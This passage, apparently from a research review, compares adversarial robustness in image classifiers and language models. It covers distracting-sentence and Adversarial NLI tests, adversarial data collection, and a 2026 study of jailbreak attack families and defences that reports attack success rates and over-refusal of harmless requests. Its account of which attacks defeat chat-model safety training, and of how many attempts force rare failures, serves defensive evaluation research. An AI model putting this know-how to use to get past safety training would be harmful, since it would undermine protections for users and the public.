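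|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images, familiar attack | 52.6% | 67.3% | 14.7 |
| New data, familiar attack | 31.6% | 42.3% | 10.7 |
| Original test images, new attacks | 26.5% | 35.2% | 8.7 |

The gain under new attacks is about 60% of the gain under the training attack. Much of the gain under new attacks probably comes from those that resemble the training attack, since the average includes an ℓ∞ attack with a larger radius and an ℓ2 attack. The two networks also differ in training method and length, so the extra images may not account for all of the improvement.

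Kaufmann and colleagues found a gain of similar size on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against their unseen attacks rose from 41.5% to 51.5% when they added 50 million generated images to ℓ∞ training and reduced the training radius from 8/255 to 4/255. In their PixMix experiments, the smaller radius gave lower accuracy against unseen attacks, so the images alone may have added more than ten percentage points.

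In Kang and colleagues' tests of networks trained without adversarial training, altering the existing images improved robustness to unseen attacks more than adding new ones. Training on about a billion images raised one network's mean score against these attacks from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix, which randomly combines simple alterations of each training image, raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without any new images.

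Only its developer's computing power limited how many ordinary games KataGo could generate. Training on those games made it superhuman, but it did not learn to recognise when a ring of stones was in danger. Starting fewer than one in a thousand training games from a cyclic position was enough to stop the original attack, but not later variants.

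## Experiments with language models

An adversary can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without changing what it shows. This is much harder to do with text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. To compare i.i.d. and adversarial test sets in language, researchers had to find other ways to make test items harder without changing the correct answers.

### A distracting sentence

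In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to passages from SQuAD, a reading test with over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The added sentence resembled the question but was about something else. For a question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the added sentence might state that someone called Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the true answer.

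The table shows average F1 scores, which measure how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| | Original passages | One random added sentence | Most harmful of several sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People also did worse in the last column, mostly because taking the worst of several answers counts every ordinary mistake. Only 27% of their new errors came from the added sentence, compared with 97% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

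These reading models date from 2016 and 2017 and are outdated, but the experiment shows how a language model's weakness can be the opposite of an image classifier's. An image classifier changes its answer when nothing meaningful in the image has changed, whereas these models took their answer from a sentence that shared many words with the question but had a different meaning.

Jia and Liang then retrained one model on passages with such sentences added. It scored 70.4 under the attack, compared with 34.8 for the same model trained on ordinary passages, and its score on unaltered passages hardly changed. When they changed the stock of false answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the ordinary one 34.3. The gain from retraining therefore fell from 35.6 points to 4.9. The retrained model had apparently learned to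 ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers.

### Test items written to defeat a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used people as the adversary. The task was natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Paid writers saw the model's answer immediately and kept writing statements until the model misclassified one or they ran out of attempts. Other people checked the labels, and the test sets contain only examples where they confirmed the model's error. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and made it the next target.

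RoBERTa, a leading language model at the time, was 92.6% accurate on the test set of SNLI, a standard dataset, after training on SNLI and one similar dataset. Its accuracy on Adversarial NLI was 31.1%, slightly worse than guessing among three answers. Adding the 163,000 adversarial training examples and a fact-checking dataset to its training data raised this to 53.7% and left accuracy on SNLI at 92.6%. Most of the gain came from the adversarial examples, since the fact-checking data alone added less than two points.

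Some of that improvement may be superficial. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of the model on the statements alone, without the passages. It scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for the full model. They take the small difference as a sign of how hard the later rounds are, but it could also mean that the full model had mostly learned how the writers tend to phrase true and false statements. In the first round the passage clearly helped, as the full model scored 73.8% and the statement-only version 49.7%.

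*Lost in Inference* (2024) tested six newer models and found that Adversarial NLI was still challenging for the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. It found almost no sign that the models had benefited from seeing the test items during training. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result doesn't show how well current ones would do.

### When the test is chosen to suit one model's failures

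BERT, the target model in the first round, scored zero on that round's test set because the set contains only items it got wrong. However, the writers produced a confirmed error in only 18% of their examples. RoBERTa, trained on the same two standard datasets, scored 47.6% on the same test set.

The bias changes direction when RoBERTa is the target. In the third round, the targeted RoBERTa models scored 20.4%, while BERT scored 33.4% after training on the same two earlier rounds. BERT was the weaker model on ordinary test sets, so ranking the two by their third-round scores would put them in the wrong order.

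Suppose two models are each right on 90% of items, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test set made of the first model's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good. If both models fail on the same items, both score 0%. The scores of models that the test set was not built against are therefore more informative, because they show how widely a weakness is shared. Adversarial NLI found weaknesses that BERT shares with RoBERTa, which was right on over 90% of ordinary items but on fewer than half of those BERT had got wrong. Adversarial NLI's passages are also longer than SNLI's and come from other sources, which may explain part of the difference.

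Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested for this bias with 18 models and four datasets. They used each model in turn as a filter. They trained simple classifiers to predict each item's label from the filter model's internal representation of that item, then deleted the items that the classifiers usually got right.

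Stronger filters produced harder test sets. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of one inference dataset, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest filter. The models' ranking also changed with the filter, and models built on the same pretrained network as the filter did especially badly. When nearly all models score between 35% and 45%, the top rank can depend on a few items.

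Filtering also leaves too many items whose labels people disagree about, and on these a model may lose points for an answer that many people would also give. Phang and colleagues found similar effects on Adversarial NLI and one other dataset written by people, but warned that two datasets are too few for firm conclusions. One way to handle disputed items is to compare a model's probabilities with the spread of answers from 100 people, as *Lost in Inference* did. It found that newer models matched this spread more closely than older ones had.

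### Training on examples that people wrote

A biased test set can still be useful for training. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning paid workers to write questions either in the ordinary way or with a bonus for each question that fooled a model. All groups worked from the same passages, so any systematic difference in the questions came from the adversarial set-up.

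The table gives the share of answers that RoBERTa got exactly right after training on 11,300 questions of each kind, averaged over the datasets in each column.

| Training questions | Three earlier adversarial test sets | Eleven other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the ordinary way | 24.3% | 45.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 33.5% | 43.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, successful ones only | 32.8% | 38.3% |

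(Kaushik and colleagues also tested a twelfth dataset, DROP, whose makers had built it adversarially. There the questions in the middle row raised accuracy from 24.4% to 38.1%.)

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on the others. Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT, which did not improve results on the adversarial tests either. These questions covered a narrower range. Only 50 of 1,130 began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones, probably because BERT was good at dates and the writers noticed. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore sees few examples of the kinds it already answered well.

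One round of attacks may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had one group of writers attack a model over 20 rounds on ten passages, and updated the model after each round. A second group attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 new statements on the same passages without trying to fool any model.

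Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the twentieth, the model trained on adversarial examples written against an updated target model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but they were worth the extra money because more ordinary examples had stopped helping much. The adversarial examples were also more varied and contained fewer clues in the wording of the statement alone.

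This is good evidence that adversarial data can improve performance on ordinary test items, a benefit that Kaushik and colleagues had mostly not found. But the test statements were about the same ten passages as the training statements. On two datasets with other passages, none of the three kinds of training changed the model's accuracy much. The twenty rounds seem to have taught the model more about these ten passages without making it better at inference in general.

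### Robust risk without a perturbation ball

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to word a request so that the model complies. Robust risk for images is defined using a perturbation set B(x) and a fixed correct label y. A chat model has neither, because an attacker may submit any text and many different replies are acceptable. Researchers can instead specify the kind of reply that the model must never give.

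Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, build a definition from this. Let q be the joint distribution of prompts x and responses y in natural language, and let h(y) = 1 if a response is harmful. They keep only the harmful part of the distribution:

q̃(x, y) = q(x, y | h(y) = 1)

robust risk(θ) = E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from q̃

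The loss L is high when the model is likely to give the harmful response y and unlikely to refuse. The perturbation δ changes the vectors that represent the words inside the model, so it need not correspond to any real text. The formula restricts δ to a perturbation set, but in the experiments the set's radius is so large that only the number of attack steps limits δ.

A trained model can have a high robust risk because the search for δ was too weak or because the training prompts don't represent the prompts that lead to harmful responses. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier defences dealt with the first problem but neglected the second, and they cite Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning can need more data. Their method, distributional adversarial training, draws prompts from a generative model of the prompt distribution instead of from a fixed list. For each of 100 harmful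 behaviours, they sampled 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best against the undefended model, and ran adversarial training on those.

They also prove that the robust risk under the generator differs from the true robust risk by at most 2Mε. Here M is the maximum absolute value of the loss, and ε is the average total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a harmful response, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Because the loss lies between −M and M, the two risks can never differ by more than 2M, so the bound is useful only if ε is small. Nobody can measure ε for natural language. The method also trains on only 16 prompts selected from 1,000, and these selected prompts don't follow the generator's distribution. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but it can't be used to predict how well the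 method will work.

### Four kinds of attack resisted, and a fifth that works

Hu and colleagues tested the 2024 chat model Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a separate benchmark, using five families of attack. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each family of attack produced a harmful response, as judged by another language model.

| Training | Optimised text | Written by another model | Random variations | Repeated plain requests | Samples from a prompt model | Any of the five |
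|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

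Continuous adversarial training, the conventional method, perturbs word vectors for a fixed list of prompts. A tester who used only the first four attack families would have concluded that it limited attackers to a success rate of at most 13%, but the fifth family succeeded on 88% of requests.

This method was trained on none of the five families, so its robustness carried over to four kinds of attack but not to the fifth. To explain this, Hu and colleagues propose that some attacks exploit quirks of one model, while others use prompts that are naturally likely to lead to a harmful response and so should work on many models. In their tests, prompts from the fifth family that worked on Llama-3-8B transferred to other models much more often than optimised text or random variations did. Adding text attacks to the vector perturbations, as MixAT does, lowered the fifth family's success rate only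 to 77%.

Distributional adversarial training reduced the any-attack rate to 36%. With 100 requests, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, where the rate was 93% after conventional training and 18% after the new method. The generated prompts and the perturbations both matter. Training on generated prompts without perturbations protected the model well against the fifth family but left it open to random variations, which succeeded on 88% of requests.

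However, only the older defences were trained without examples of the fifth family. The new method was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the test attack, although for different requests. The drop from 88% to 32% therefore resembles generalisation to new examples of a known attack. Against the other four families, the new method did about as well as conventional training. The experiment does not show how it would do against a sixth family. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests judging such methods by their success against attacks held out of training. For the new method, that would mean excluding the generator's prompts from either training or testing.

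The percentages also depend on how many attempts each family makes. A family counts as successful on a request if any attempt works, and three of the five families made about 1,000 attempts per request. If each attempt had an independent chance of only 0.2%, at least one of 1,000 would succeed 86% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests are easier than others, but the calculation still shows that a test with one random prompt per request could find almost no failures in a model that a persistent attacker nearly always defeats. AISI's agenda likewise argues that safety arguments based on average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force the rare cases.

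### More prompts or better prompts

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of generated prompts per behaviour. The fifth family succeeded on 54% of requests with one prompt and on 22% with 16. The main table gives 32% for the same family with 16 prompts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The models in this experiment answered fewer harmless requests, so their training probably pushed harder towards refusal.

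More samples helped, as extra images do on CIFAR-10, but they explain only part of the improvement. The attack success rate was 88% after conventional training on the fixed list, and 54% with just one well-chosen generated prompt per behaviour. About half of the total improvement therefore seems to come from using a different kind of prompt.

In another comparison that supports this, Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, then adjusted both to answer the same number of harmless requests. The fifth family succeeded on 22% of requests against the first model and 61% against the second. Training on one effective prompt therefore helped more than training on 16 ineffective ones. Even the ineffective prompts may have been better than the fixed list, much as very blurry generated images still helped a little on CIFAR-10.

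This makes the sample-complexity argument less convincing as the main explanation. In Schmidt and colleagues' proof, the training examples come from the right distribution but are too few. Here the fixed list seems to come from the wrong distribution, so more of the same prompts might not have helped much. An experiment that enlarged the fixed list without changing its source would distinguish between the two explanations.

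### The cost in refused harmless requests

XSTest measures whether a model also refuses harmless requests. The original Llama-3-8B complied with 66.0% of them, and with 46.4% after either conventional or distributional adversarial training. On Qwen2.5-14B, distributional training lowered compliance more than conventional training did. The original model complied with 74.8% of the requests, compared with 54.4% after conventional training and 46.4% after distributional training.

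General knowledge declined much less. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 63.8% before training and 63.9% after. Qwen lost 1.6 points on MMLU and 4.6 on a set of easy science questions. Reporting only exam scores would therefore hide most of the decline. It would also hide the easiest way to look robust, which is to refuse every request and so have an attack success rate of zero.

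The balance between robustness and refusal is adjustable. When Hu and colleagues tuned their method so that Llama complied with almost as many harmless requests as before training, it was still about as robust against the fifth family as the older defences. That robustness is modest, but it came with a much smaller drop in compliance than the older defences caused. Circuit breakers appear to cause no drop, with 67.2% compliance, but their training data included XSTest, so the figure isn't comparable.

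### Calls for simpler measurements

Results on image models became more reliable when researchers agreed on a perturbation set and a standard ensemble of attacks. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that research on chat models lacks both and may repeat the earlier cycle, in which defences looked strong until someone tested them properly.

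Schwinn and colleagues complain that automatic attacks on language models are weak. When they wrote, skilled people still did better. Gradient attacks on an undefended image classifier succeed almost every time, but text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't follow the gradient in small steps. In Hu and colleagues' table, optimised text succeeded on only 39% of requests against the original Llama-3-8B, which other attacks defeated almost every time. A 4% success rate for this attack against a defended model is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

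Athalye and colleagues count it as a warning sign when an image attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. This sign can't be applied directly to chat models, because attackers can already write anything and automatic attacks still fail.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder too, because people disagree about what counts as harmful and the language models used as judges can be unreliable. Some benchmarks also count copyright violations together with dangerous advice, although a developer may never have trained the model to avoid violating copyright. The score then depends on both how well the model resists attacks and what its developer wanted it to do.

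Schwinn and colleagues propose narrower problems with clear answers. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use a listed slur, which a simple program can detect. They could also train a model to reveal a secret key only after a particular input. Since a successful input is known to exist, failing to find it would show a weakness in the attack. Schwinn and colleagues also call for open models, shared code and public leaderboards, because commercial models change without notice and independently re-testing large models is expensive.

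The best objection, which the paper discusses, is that simple problems can leave out what matters. People discovered that ordinary rewordings of a harmful request defeat many chat models, which automatic attacks had not revealed. A benchmark built around one narrow behaviour might have missed this too. Real products also filter the model's input and output, which a test of the model alone ignores. These text filters have worked better than attempts to detect altered images did, because they can assess what a request or reply means.

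Narrow tests seem most useful for comparing attacks, and broad tests for finding out whether a defence is good enough to rely on. Two of the researchers who made these proposals also worked on Hu and colleagues' paper a year later. That paper follows their recommendation to use open models and a shared code base, but still depends on a language model to judge harm.

### How far the image results carry over

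Of the findings from image models, poor transfer between attacks carries over most clearly to language models. Jia and Liang's reading model and the conventionally trained Llama both resisted the attacks used to develop or check their defences but failed against a different one. Image networks trained on one kind of perturbation behave the same way. None of these results depends on defining a ball of small perturbations around each input.

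It is much less certain that chat models have a robust generalisation gap like the one on CIFAR-10. To measure the gap, researchers would have to run the same attacks on the training requests and on new ones. Hu and colleagues report attack success rates only for new requests, so a model with a rate of 36% could be almost perfectly robust on the training requests or similarly weak on them. They also don't track robustness during training, so they don't test for robust overfitting.

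The loss of ordinary performance from adversarial training may also respond differently to extra data. On CIFAR-10, extra images reduced the loss of standard accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, compliance with harmless requests stayed at about 40% whether the model trained on one generated prompt per behaviour or 16. That isn't surprising, because all the added prompts were harmful. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones might reduce the loss, since the model would learn to distinguish between them.

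The sizes of the gaps can't be compared between image classifiers and language models because they are measured differently. A robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 is the accuracy under changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. An attack success rate of 36% for a language model depends on the five families of attack used, the number of attempts allowed and the judge that decides which outputs are harmful. Allowing more attempts could raise the rate without any change in the model.
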